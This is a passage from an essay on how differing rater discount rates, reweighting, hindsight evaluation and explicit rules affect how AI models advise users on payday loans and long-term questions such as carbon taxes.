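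Even a well-chosen pool would contain people with different discount rates, and averaging them can produce plans that change as time passes. Klassen and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis that a system serving such people generally needs rewards that depend on what has happened so far. Suppose a patient and an impatient person, with yearly factors of 0.9 and 0.5 like the raters in the earlier example, start with equal influence over a long plan. If the system sticks to the original plan, the patient person has about 95% of the influence after five years. If it restores equal influence every year, it will keep revising the plan.

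Reweighting is cheaper than hiring but can rely too heavily on a few people. If 4 of 40 raters are short of money, compared with 30% of the users who ask about debt, the company would have to triple those four raters' weight. The pool would then be about as informative as 28 equally weighted raters, and four people would represent that 30% of users. The company would also need to ask its raters about their finances.

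The most direct remedy for poor foresight is to judge later outcomes, as in the hindsight experiment with shoppers. The company would learn whether users who took the loan kept their homes and whether they repaid on time. It still wouldn't know how many dollars of later debt a month of secure housing is worth, and the outcomes of a carbon tax would arrive far too late.

Personalization suits questions about a user's own life, but a model shouldn't guess someone's patience from signs of poverty. Income is a bad predictor of a person's discount rate, and relying on it might lead the model to steer poor users towards loans and rich users towards savings. The model would do better to ask about the user's situation and whether they had planned to avoid such debt. Some users won't want to answer questions when the rent is due tomorrow, so the model still needs a default.

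An explicit rule could supply that default. For the payday question, it might spell out what Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents already seem to imply, that the model should explain the costs and alternatives and leave the choice to the user. For questions about later generations, it might tell the model not to treat people's welfare as less important merely because they will be born later. People could disagree with both rules, but they would know what the company had chosen, which is hard to work out when the choice is only implicit in thousands of ratings.
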